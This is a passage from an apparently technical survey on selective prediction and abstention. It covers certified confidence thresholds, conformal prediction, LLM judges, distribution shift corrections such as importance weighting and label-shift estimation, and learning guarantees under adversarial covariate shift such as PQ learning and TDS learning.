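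The same irregularity can break methods that pick the most lenient threshold that looks safe. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample to LEC, a method that some of them had published earlier that year. LEC is meant to keep the error rate, averaged over calibration sets, at or below a target α. It picks the lowest confidence threshold at which the number of mistakes plus one is at most α times the number of accepted inputs. But after this condition fails at one threshold, a chance run of correct answers can make it hold again at a lower one. In the counterexample, which uses an artificial distribution, 25 calibration inputs and a target of 20%, the exact error rate is 20.8%.

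The new method starts from a threshold certified on separate data and lets it become more lenient by only a limited number of inputs. It again guarantees the average error rate, but it is quite conservative. On question-answering data, exact binomial tests of 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction gave higher coverage than this method in 51 of 60 comparisons. These tests also certify the particular threshold the designer will use.

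### How this differs from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a popular distribution-free method, gives a different guarantee. It outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a probability of at least, say, 90%. One common version scores each label as one minus the model's probability for it. The designer computes this score for the true label of each calibration input and chooses a cutoff so that about 90% of the scores are at or below it. With 99 calibration inputs, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff, and it tends to be larger for hard inputs.

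If a classifier answers only when the set has a single label, the 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers. Suppose 80% of inputs get a set of several labels that always contains the true one, and the other 20% get a single label that is right half the time. The sets contain the true label for 80% + 10% = 90% of inputs, as guaranteed, but only 50% of the answers are correct.

If the sets miss the true label for at most a fraction α of all inputs, and a fraction c of inputs get a single label, then

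selective accuracy ≥ 1 − α/c.

The example meets this bound exactly. As with the ECE, dividing by the coverage c makes the guarantee weak when the system answers few of its inputs. To guarantee 95% accuracy at 20% coverage this way, the sets would have to contain the true label 99% of the time. Testing the accepted answers directly is a better way to certify their accuracy.

### Language models as judges

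Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers people would prefer. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accepted such a judgement only when the model's confidence was above a threshold. They began with a small model, Mistral-7B, passed low-confidence cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, and abstained if GPT-4's confidence was also too low. To measure confidence, they prompted each model several times with example judgements from different annotators and averaged the resulting probabilities. They set the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing on 500 human judgements, with δ = 0.1.

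They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement with people on the test cases reached the target. The targets were 90% for TL;DR, a set of summaries, and 85% for ChatArena, a set of chatbot conversations.

| Method | TL;DR coverage | TL;DR splits on target | ChatArena coverage | ChatArena splits on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
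| GPT-4, lowest threshold with observed agreement on target | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Certified cascade of three models | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The method in the first row relies on the theorem that a calibrated model's accuracy is at least its threshold, and it misses the target nearly every time on ChatArena because the judge is overconfident. The method in the second row uses the same kind of labelled data as the third but leaves no margin for chance, so it misses the target about half the time. The certified cascade meets the target in about 91% of splits, close to the 90% guaranteed at δ = 0.1. On ChatArena, the two cheaper models made more than 80% of the cascade's judgements.

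People also disagreed more on the cases where the judges abstained. On ChatArena, human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those cases and 90% on the rest. Coverage is therefore limited partly by real disagreement about which answer is better, and a more capable judge wouldn't remove that disagreement.

### Clicking on a screen

A program that operates a computer for someone has to find the right button before it clicks, and a wrong click might approve a payment. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) applies a certified threshold to this task. The system samples ten locations from a small model and measures how widely they scatter across the screen. If the scatter is below the threshold, the system clicks. Otherwise, it passes the task to the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

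The test data consisted of 1,581 screenshots with instructions, a fifth of which were used for calibration. With the small model Holo1.5-7B and a 34% limit on the error rate of accepted clicks, the whole system was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini alone and 52.4% for Holo alone. So the threshold divided the work well between two models of similar accuracy. But a 34% limit is far too loose for payments, and the guarantee doesn't cover Gemini's clicks. Another small model, GTA1-7B, couldn't meet any of the tested limits below 46%.

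The stated confidence of 95% is also too high. The proof in *SafeGround* covers one fixed threshold, but the algorithm tries the uncertainty score of every calibration example as a threshold, tests each at the full δ, and keeps the most lenient one that passes. The algorithm printed by Dong and Shinnou has the same flaw, although their theorem includes the correction for multiple tests. Stopping at the first failure would repair both algorithms, provided the first threshold accepts enough inputs to have a chance of passing. *SafeGround* reports the mean and standard deviation of the error over 100 random splits, which don't show whether the missing correction matters in practice. The guarantee concerns how often the error on a single split exceeds the limit, which Jung and colleagues did measure.

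### A certified threshold or calibrated probabilities

Certifying a threshold takes far less data than certifying probabilities. In the earlier example of histogram binning with a 99% target, the hospital needed about 7,600 x-rays in the top bin, of which the model got 99.5% right. If the hospital instead fixes a single threshold in advance and allows the same 10% chance that the guarantee fails, 800 accepted x-rays with four mistakes are enough.

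The certificate gives the hospital only the average accuracy above the threshold. Suppose that average is 95%, but the model is right on 97% of the most confident nine tenths of the accepted x-rays and on 77% of the rest. If one mistake is as bad as ten second opinions, the doctor should ask for a second opinion on every x-ray in the least confident tenth. The doctor can't work this out from the certificate, or use it to find a new threshold when that ratio changes, but could do both with calibrated probabilities.

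The difference is smaller if users disagree only about the target. After a Bonferroni correction, the bounds for all 20 thresholds hold simultaneously. One department can then pick a threshold certified at 95%, and another can pick a stricter one certified at 99%, without collecting new data.

A hospital can also combine the two approaches by recalibrating the model on one part of its labelled data and certifying a threshold on the other. The recalibrated probabilities help doctors with individual decisions, and the certificate of accuracy for accepted answers remains valid even if the recalibration went wrong.

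### When the certificate fails or never arrives

The certificate, like the theorem about calibrated thresholds, concerns an average, which can hide poor accuracy on one group of inputs. The certified rate is also a long-run rate, so a small batch of answers can exceed it. If the true risk is exactly 5%, there is a 38% chance of more than five mistakes in the next 100 answers.

The calibration inputs must be independent and come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. Fifty-nine x-rays of ten patients do not count as 59 independent examples, because a model that misreads one image of a patient will probably misread that patient's other images. Near-identical questions in a language model's test set cause the same problem.

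Finally, there may be no threshold that passes. The next table gives the average coverage that Wang, Ye and colleagues obtained for Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model from 2024, with binomial tests of 20 thresholds at 95% confidence. ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests, while TriviaQA requires the model to recall facts from memory.

| Permitted error | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
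|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.9% | 55.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 76.8% | 19.1% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 55.9% |
| 30% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 75.0% |

On ARC-Challenge, the model was wrong on 4.7% of all questions, so it could have answered everything and met the 5% target. The calibration set was too small to prove this, which reduced coverage by about 8 points. On TriviaQA, at the same 5% target, the tests certified nothing. LEC accepted 8.4% of the questions, but 6.3% of those answers were wrong.

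More data helps in the first situation but may not in the second. If a model accepts 30 calibration inputs and gets them all right, the bound on its risk is 9.5%, and a larger sample might bring it below 5%. If the model gets 8% of even its most confident answers wrong, it can't meet the 5% target however large the sample is.

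## What happens when deployment data differ from the calibration data?

Calibration and certified thresholds both depend on past labelled data. If the x-rays a hospital receives next year differ from those in its calibration set, neither guarantee necessarily holds. The possible damage depends on the size of the difference, and a correction works only if it suits the kind of change that occurred.

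### Three kinds of shift

- In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input has the same label probabilities as before. For example, a hospital might start receiving more x-rays from an old scanner.
- In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but inputs with a given label look the same as before. Pneumonia might become more common in winter without looking any different on an x-ray.
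- If the labelling rule changes, the same input can have a different label than before, for example because the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) relates covariate shift and label shift to cause and effect. Covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the label, while label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, such as diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. If a cough is the only input, a pneumonia epidemic raises the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia, so the covariate shift assumption fails.

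Label shift can make high-confidence predictions mostly wrong. Suppose 0.1% of patients in the calibration data have pneumonia, but 5% of patients have it in winter. Among the x-rays that a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of pneumonia, about 85% show it in winter. The model answers "no pneumonia" for these x-rays with a confidence of 0.9, but is right only about 15% of the time.

The labelling rule for film ratings changes as people's tastes change. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested a recommender system on later ratings than those it had learned from. When confidence was based on the number of past ratings, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. Basing confidence on disagreement between models, or on how recent the ratings were, reduced the number of these drops in accuracy from three to one or two.

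### How covariate shift breaks calibration

Suppose a model gives every input a confidence of 0.9. It is always right on one half of the inputs and right 80% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 90% and it is perfectly calibrated. If only inputs like those in the second half appear in deployment, accuracy falls to 80%, although no input's label probabilities have changed. The theorem about thresholds, which guaranteed 90% accuracy at t = 0.9, no longer applies.

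The hospital can't see this in the model's output, because the confidences and the coverage are the same as before. The model was vulnerable because of its grouping loss, which comes from differences in true accuracy among inputs that share a confidence. If every confidence equalled the true probability that the prediction for that input was correct, the model would stay calibrated under any covariate shift.

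### Two bounds on the damage

Let P be the distribution of the calibration data and Q the distribution of the deployment data. If the model has coverage c and selective risk r under P, it accepts and misclassifies a fraction c·r of all inputs from P. For example, at 60% coverage and 2% selective risk, this fraction is 1.2%.

The total variation distance D is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "Accepted and wrong" is such an event, so

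Q(accepted and wrong) ≤ c·r + D.

A distance of 0.05 raises the limit on wrong answers from 1.2% to 6.2% of all inputs. Dividing this limit by the new coverage gives the limit on the new selective risk. If coverage stays at 60%, up to 6.2/60, or about 10.3%, of the answers can be wrong. These limits hold for all three kinds of shift if D compares inputs together with their labels.

Covariate shift allows a different bound. The density ratio w(x) is how many times more common the input x is in deployment than in the calibration data. Since label probabilities stay the same, each input's contribution to the error is multiplied by w(x). If w(x) is never more than W, then

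Q(accepted and wrong) ≤ W·c·r.

A largest ratio of 3 permits 3.6% of all inputs to be accepted and wrong, which is 6% of the answers at 60% coverage.

The ratio bound depends on the new coverage, which the hospital can measure without labels. At 30% coverage, the limit would be 12% instead of 6%. Under the distance bound, the error rate on accepted inputs can't exceed r + D/c, where c is the old coverage, even if coverage drops. The most harmful way to move 5% of the inputs is from accepted right answers to accepted wrong ones, which leaves coverage unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot bound the extra selective classification gap under shift by a similar distance, but they don't divide by the coverage. In this example their limit would be 5 points, but the gap can grow by 8.3 points.

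Which bound is more useful depends on the shift. If the selective risk was only 0.1% before the shift, a density ratio of 3 limits it to 0.3% afterward, but a distance of 0.05 limits it only to 8.4%. If instead 1% of the x-rays come from a scanner absent from the calibration data, the density ratio is infinite, but the distance can be as small as 0.01, in which case the risk rises by at most 1.7 percentage points. Both bounds can be far too pessimistic. If a new scanner tints all its images slightly, the distance could be 1 even if the tint causes no extra errors.

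### Calibration and ranking under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, after replacing some of the categories in its input at random. They fitted temperature scaling, the usual correction, using only undistorted validation data. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions, with the upper quartile in brackets.

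| Data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Ad clicks | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Temperature scaling still helped on the images, but much less as the distortion grew, and it made the ad-click model worse. On a quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, the ECE was at least 0.18 (the upper quartile). At 50% coverage, an ECE of 0.18 can lower selective accuracy by 36 points.

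Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included sixty unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. A classifier can't name a class it wasn't trained on, so it can avoid errors on the unfamiliar classes only by abstaining.

Shift can also worsen the ranking of inputs. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other question sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so it ranked some wrong answers to them above right answers to familiar questions.

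They then trained a second, small model to predict whether an answer was right, using the passage length, the answer length and the five largest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from another dataset that was not in the test.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
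| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

So labels from one unfamiliar source helped somewhat with another. But these coverages are the highest possible at each accuracy on the test questions, and a developer without labels from the new source wouldn't know which threshold achieves them.

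Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap between selective classifiers and a perfect ranking under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10 images, the gap grew as the distortion became more severe. It also grew on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, when the test images came from a different hospital. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. Some of the increase may reflect lower accuracy.

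### Certified thresholds under shift

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* compares two ways of splitting the same data to test whether certified thresholds still hold for groups of inputs missing from the calibration data. The synthetic data had six groups with different error rates. A random split put all six groups in both the calibration and the test data, while a grouped split used three for calibration and the other three for testing. With exact binomial bounds, a 10% risk limit and 90% confidence, the risk exceeded the limit in none of the 100 random splits and in 27 of the 100 grouped splits.

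The hardest groups caused most of the failures. In an experiment on detecting AI-generated images, the researchers withheld three of seven image generators from calibration at a time. With a 20% limit, the threshold never failed if the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. Certifying a threshold for each known group and using the strictest one prevented nearly all failures in the synthetic test at the 10% limit, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

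*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader test on language models that choose from a list of options and give each one a probability. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B three times each on four familiar tasks, such as sorting news articles, and corrected the confidences with temperature scaling. They tested the models in nine shifted environments. These included bank customers' questions with 77 possible topics, news articles with altered topic frequencies, requests that fitted none of the offered options, and familiar questions with reordered or reworded options.

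After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the smaller model's ECE was 0.018 on the familiar tasks and 0.087 on average under shift. The larger model's ECE was 0.038 and 0.078. Without either correction, the average under shift was 0.289 for the smaller model and 0.182 for the larger, so corrections made on familiar data still reduced ECE under shift by more than half.

The thresholds came from fixed-sequence testing at 90% confidence. Nine environments and three training runs give 27 tests per model. The last three columns show how many of those tests had an error rate above the target.

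| Model | Score and threshold | Coverage, 10% target | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Largest probability, pooled threshold | 43.4% | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| | Learned score, pooled threshold | 37.9% | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| | Full system | 33.3% | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| | Full system's score, stricter threshold | 32.8% | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Largest probability, pooled threshold | 55.5% | 6 | 5 | 9 |
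| | Learned score, pooled threshold | 55.8% | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| | Full system | 60.1% | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| | Full system's score, stricter threshold | 52.7% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers certified the pooled thresholds on the familiar tasks and two additional tasks together. The full system uses a threshold from the familiar tasks. For inputs that look unfamiliar, it switches to a stricter threshold if the additional tasks require one. The rows marked "stricter threshold" show the results of applying the stricter of the two to every input. That rule had the fewest failures, but the researchers found it only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

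At the 5% target, the full system couldn't certify any threshold in five of the six runs and abstained on every input, including familiar ones, so the zeros there are not a success. In four of those runs, no candidate threshold had few enough errors. In the fifth, testing stopped when the strictest candidate failed, although later ones would have passed.

Abstaining on everything also counts as meeting the target in the other columns. In the run that Saeed and colleagues detail, the thresholds for a 10% target released no answers to the bank customers' questions. On MMLU, a broad exam, the larger model with the learned score answered 66.5% of the questions and got 16% of those wrong. The 27 tests also reuse the same questions across runs, so their counts describe these environments and can't be read as a failure rate for shifts in general.

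### Reweighting the calibration data

If the shift is a covariate shift and the density ratio is known, importance weighting can correct for it. Each calibration input gets the weight w(x), so inputs that are more common in deployment count for more:

estimated selective accuracy = Σ w_i·Z_i / Σ w_i, summed over the accepted calibration inputs.

In the example with accuracies of 1.0 and 0.8, the first kind of input gets a weight of 0 and the second gets a weight of 2. The estimate is then 80%, which is correct.

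The price is a smaller effective sample size, the number of equally weighted inputs that would give an equally precise estimate. For m inputs it is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², or about m / E[w²] for a large sample.

The next table shows what this means for 1,000 calibration x-rays from a new scanner and an old one.

| Old scanner's share, calibration | Old scanner's share, deployment | Weight, old scanner | Effective sample size |
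|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 610 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 500 |
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 190 |
| 5% | 100% | 20 | 50 |

In the last row, only the 50 x-rays from the old scanner still count. Certifying a risk below 5% takes at least 59 accepted inputs, so the hospital couldn't do it even if the model made no mistakes.

Weighting calibration data to match deployment data reduces the effective number of calibration inputs, and the loss is much worse when many measurements change at once. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, with known weights, the typical calibration error of conformal prediction is on the order of √(E[w²]/m), where w is the weight on a calibration input and m is the number of calibration inputs. It also proves that no threshold rule for a fixed score can do better on every problem. If a normally distributed measurement shifts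 by 2.5 standard deviations, E[w²] is about 518, and 10,000 calibration inputs are only as useful as about 19 would be without the shift. Ten independent measurements that each shift by 0.8 standard deviations have a similar effect.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tests weighting on data from a physical robot, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Without weights, the share containing the outcome fell from 90.2% to 55% as the shift grew. Weights learned from data restored it to 90.9%, but the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73 and the intervals became wider.

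The binomial certificate assumes equal weights, but a designer can still use it by discarding data at random. If the weights never exceed W, the designer keeps each calibration input with probability w(x)/W. The remaining inputs are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the usual test applies. On average, m/W inputs remain, or 100 of 1,000 in the table's third row.

### Where the weights come from

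In practice, the density ratio has to be estimated. A common method is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) does this for anomaly detection. This method needs no labels for the deployment data. If both sets are equally large and the classifier gives an x-ray a 75% chance of coming from deployment, the weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

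This correction for miscalibration therefore depends on the calibration of another model. The largest weights are the most sensitive to errors in that model. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point can double an input's influence. The paper limits this effect by replacing the highest and lowest 5% of weights with less extreme ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a gentler alternative that raises all the weights to a power below 1. Both methods make the estimate more stable but leave part of the shift uncorrected, and the best compromise depends on things the designer doesn't know, such as how heavy the density ratio's tail is.

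Estimated weights can give less variable results than true ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares them in a simulation with 2,000 calibration inputs. Estimating the ratio with a separate sample from the old distribution increased the variance of the result. Using the calibration inputs themselves and an equal number of deployment inputs did not increase the variance, and with four times as many deployment inputs it was lower than with the true weights. This is probably because estimated weights also correct for chance imbalances in the calibration sample. However, the researchers knew the mathematical form of the ratio and only had to estimate its parameters, which is unrealistic for x-rays.

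Weighting on a few features instead of the whole input avoids the difficulty but can give a wrong estimate. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* warns that a covariate shift in the full input may not be one in the reduced input. The two kinds of input with confidence 0.9 are an example. If the designer weights only by confidence, every weight is 1 because the confidences haven't changed, so the estimate stays at 90% when the true value is 80%.

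Reweighting the calibration data cannot help with inputs that never occur in it. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes the density ratio is bounded or known exactly.

### Correcting for new label frequencies

Label shift is easier to correct because it requires only one weight per label instead of one per input. Lipton and colleagues estimate these weights without new labels. This works because inputs with a given label have the same distribution as before, so the model makes each kind of mistake on them at the same rate.

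Suppose a detector flags 80% of x-rays with pneumonia and 5% of those without, and 10% of the calibration patients have pneumonia. In deployment it flags 20% of all x-rays. If the new rate of pneumonia is π, then

0.8π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.2, so π = 0.2.

Pneumonia has become twice as common, so its weight is 2, and the weight for healthy patients is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. With more labels, finding the weights requires solving a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each prediction for each true label.

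If f is the old, calibrated probability of pneumonia, the corrected probability is

2f / (2f + 0.89(1 − f)).

The confidence in the answer "no pneumonia" falls from 0.95 to about 0.89, so with a threshold of 0.95, that x-ray would go to the radiologist. The formula requires calibrated probabilities, but the weights can be estimated without them, even from a biased or inaccurate model, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible.

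However, a poor model makes the weights very uncertain. With 400 unlabelled x-rays, the observed 20% has a standard error of 2 points. The detector's two flagging rates differ by 0.75, so the error in π is 2/0.75, or about 2.7 points. If the rates were 30% and 20%, the error would be 20 points. Lipton and colleagues' general bound on the squared error in the weights likewise shrinks with more labelled and unlabelled data, but grows as 1/σ², where σ is close to zero if the model can hardly distinguish some of the labels.

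*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with two others. One adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1, which makes them less erratic. The other chooses the label frequencies that make the deployment data most likely, but it uses the model's probabilities as if they were the true ones, so it relies on the model being calibrated.

Monitoring predicted labels can also reveal a label shift when monitoring confidences does not. In experiments by Saeed and colleagues, the topic frequencies changed but each news article still looked ordinary, and methods based on confidence or on the inputs' internal representations detected at most 1% of these shifts. A test that compared the frequencies of predicted labels with their usual values detected 95% of them with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 articles. Its false alarm rates on unshifted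 streams were 6% and 10%, respectively.

An alarm doesn't show what kind of shift has occurred. The detector in the example might flag more x-rays because pneumonia has become more common, or because a new scanner makes healthy lungs look suspicious. If 10% of patients still have pneumonia but the false alarm rate has risen from 5% to 13.3%, the detector also flags 20% of x-rays. The label-shift correction would double the estimated rate of pneumonia even though the true rate hadn't changed.

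### Labelling some of the new data

Labels from the deployment data settle such questions, and they are the only way to correct for a changed labelling rule. A few labels can be enough to find a large problem. In the example where accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, a sample of 100 labelled inputs would give an estimate of about 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The designer could then lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8.

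Certifying a strict threshold takes more labelled data. After adapting their models to new tasks, Saeed and colleagues certified a new threshold for each task on 160 labelled examples, with a 10% risk limit. On requests that might fit none of the options, the larger model answered 67% of the test items and got 3.5% of those wrong. Neither model could answer any of the bank customers' questions. On a set of financial tweets, the smaller model answered only 1.2% of the items, and 40% of those answers were wrong.

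Sampling error in the 160 examples probably doesn't explain the result for the tweets. Certifying a 10% limit at 90% confidence takes at least 22 accepted examples without a mistake. A threshold that accepts 1.2% of inputs would accept about two of the 160, too few to certify the limit. The system chooses a threshold by guessing which task each input belongs to, so it probably mistook a few tweets for another task and applied that task's more lenient threshold. The smaller model also exceeded the 10% limit on the familiar tasks, with 11.6% errors at 64.5% coverage.

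## Which guarantees survive unknown or adversarial shifts?

To correct for a shift, a hospital has to know what kind of shift it is or label some of the new data, and it may be unable to do either. Some guarantees hold without either, even if an adversary designs the shift, but most of them put no useful limit on how often the model abstains.

### Abstaining where consistent classifiers disagree

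*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proposed PQ learning, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. P and Q may have nothing in common, but one fixed classifier from a known class must determine the labels in both.

For example, suppose a blood test is positive when a measurement lies in some unknown interval. The training examples are positive at 4, 5 and 6 and negative at 2 and 8. The interval from 4 to 6 fits them, but so does the interval from 2.5 to 7.5. Only the second contains 3, so the learner abstains on a new measurement of 3. Every interval that fits the examples contains 5.5 and excludes 9, so the learner can safely label 5.5 positive and 9 negative.

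Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any class:

1. Train a classifier h that fits the labelled examples.
2. Among the classifiers in the class that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

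The true rule fits the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never abstains on a training input, because all the candidates agree there, so it will rarely abstain on new inputs from P.

With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

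Q(accepted and wrong) ≤ 2ε* and P(abstain) ≤ ε*, where ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, so with 100,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the learner gives a wrong answer on at most 8.9% of test inputs and abstains on at most 4.5% of inputs like the training data. A linear classifier with 1,000 features would need about 100 million examples of each kind for similar limits. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable for some classes, which is slower than the rate of about d/n without a shift.

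The first limit is on wrong answers as a fraction of all test inputs, so selective accuracy is at least 1 − 2ε*/c, where c is the coverage on the test data. In the interval example, this lower bound is 82% at 50% coverage. The second limit applies only to inputs from P, because no method can guarantee coverage on inputs unlike anything in training. If D is the total variation distance between P and Q, the learner abstains on at most ε* + D of the test inputs, which is 34.5% in the same example when D = 0.3.

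### Why the learner needs the test inputs

If a selective classifier can't use the unlabelled test inputs, an adversary could find a single mistake and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. Half of their test set was ordinary letters, and the other half was thousands of nearly identical copies of one misclassified image per letter. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain, rejected 24% of the inputs and had an error rate of 77%. (That figure probably refers to the copies alone, since they can't make up 77% of the inputs it accepted.) When capital letters, which the network had not seen in training, replaced the copies, its error rate was 0.8%. A simpler version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejects those that are clearly test inputs, worked on both sets.

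The guarantee also holds if an adversary who knows h and the training data chooses the whole test set. But the learner must see a batch of inputs before deciding which to answer. A hospital could do this with routine x-rays at the end of the day, but not in an emergency.

The assumption about labels is more restrictive. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, the guarantee no longer applies. Noisy labels also weaken it. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on up to a fraction η of inputs in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the error rate on Q and the abstention rate on P both stay below √(η/8). If η is 2%, this limit is 5%.

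### The cost of computing the answer

Rejectron repeats step 2 at most 1/ε times. Each time, it builds an artificial data set in which each training input appears n + 1 times with h's label and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite label. It then selects the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on this set, but finding such a classifier is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

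Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that an easier, one-sided task is enough. Their algorithm splits the inputs by whether h labels them "yes" or "no". Within each part, it trains classifiers to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and abstains on whatever they flag. They also prove that PQ learning and this one-sided task are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Even so, an efficient PQ learning method for rules of the form "all of these features are present" would also solve the problem of learning rules that combine several such conditions with "or", which was still open in May 2026.

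Faster algorithms exist if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for several basic function classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gave much faster algorithms for some classes, which repeatedly remove regions that are far more common in the test data than in the training data.

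Their result also allows noisy labels and a labelling rule that drifts, but the error limit can be large. Suppose the best classifier is wrong on 1% of the training data and 1% of the test data, and the learner may abstain on 10% of inputs like the training data. The limit on accepted errors is then 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1 = 21%, plus a small term that shrinks with more data. None of these theorems gives a useful limit for a large neural network that reads x-rays, because its VC dimension is very large and x-ray pixels don't follow a normal distribution.

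### Rejecting a whole data set

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner can reject the entire test set instead of individual inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires that, with high probability, the classifier has error at most ε on the test distribution if the learner accepts, and the learner accepts if the training and test inputs have the same distribution.

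One method compares the average of each feature, and of products of up to k features, in the two data sets. If these averages match closely, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the prediction. Otherwise, it rejects. For 100 features and products of up to three different features, it compares 166,750 averages, and the number grows quickly with k.

The definition lets the learner reject a harmless shift. A test that rejected every data set from a new scanner would satisfy it, even if the scanner only tinted the images. If no single classifier is accurate on both distributions, the error limit has to grow in proportion to λ, the smallest possible sum of a classifier's errors on the two.

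Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that an efficient method for rejecting whole data sets gives an efficient method for deciding whether to abstain on each input, and vice versa, if the method works for every training distribution. This holds even though rejecting whole data sets seems easier. When a TDS learner rejects, it has found some difference between the training and test data. Their procedure turns this difference into a weak test for single inputs and strengthens the test by dividing the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only test data. In the other regions, it uses a classifier that the learner accepted there, or gives a fixed answer if test inputs are very rare.

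TDS learning without assumptions about the training distribution is therefore also computationally hard for halfspaces, which are yes-or-no rules based on a weighted sum of features. The difficulty disappears if, before receiving the test set, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. For x-rays, a radiologist would have to label images that the algorithm selects.

### Stopping partway through a task

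A robot or a self-driving car makes many decisions in a row, and a mistake can take it into situations it has never encountered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The learner is given the expert's actions in the training environment. In the new environment, it is given only the situations the expert passed through, as in dashcam footage that doesn't show how the driver moved the wheel.

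The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of other policies that also fit them, called validators. The system follows the first policy until any validator would act differently, then stops. A small set is enough because of a symmetry. If we draw K validators and a competing policy at random from the same distribution, the competitor has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of disagreeing with the first policy before any validator does, or 1% with 99 validators. A minimax argument then gives a way to draw validator sets that works against every competitor, including the expert's true policy.

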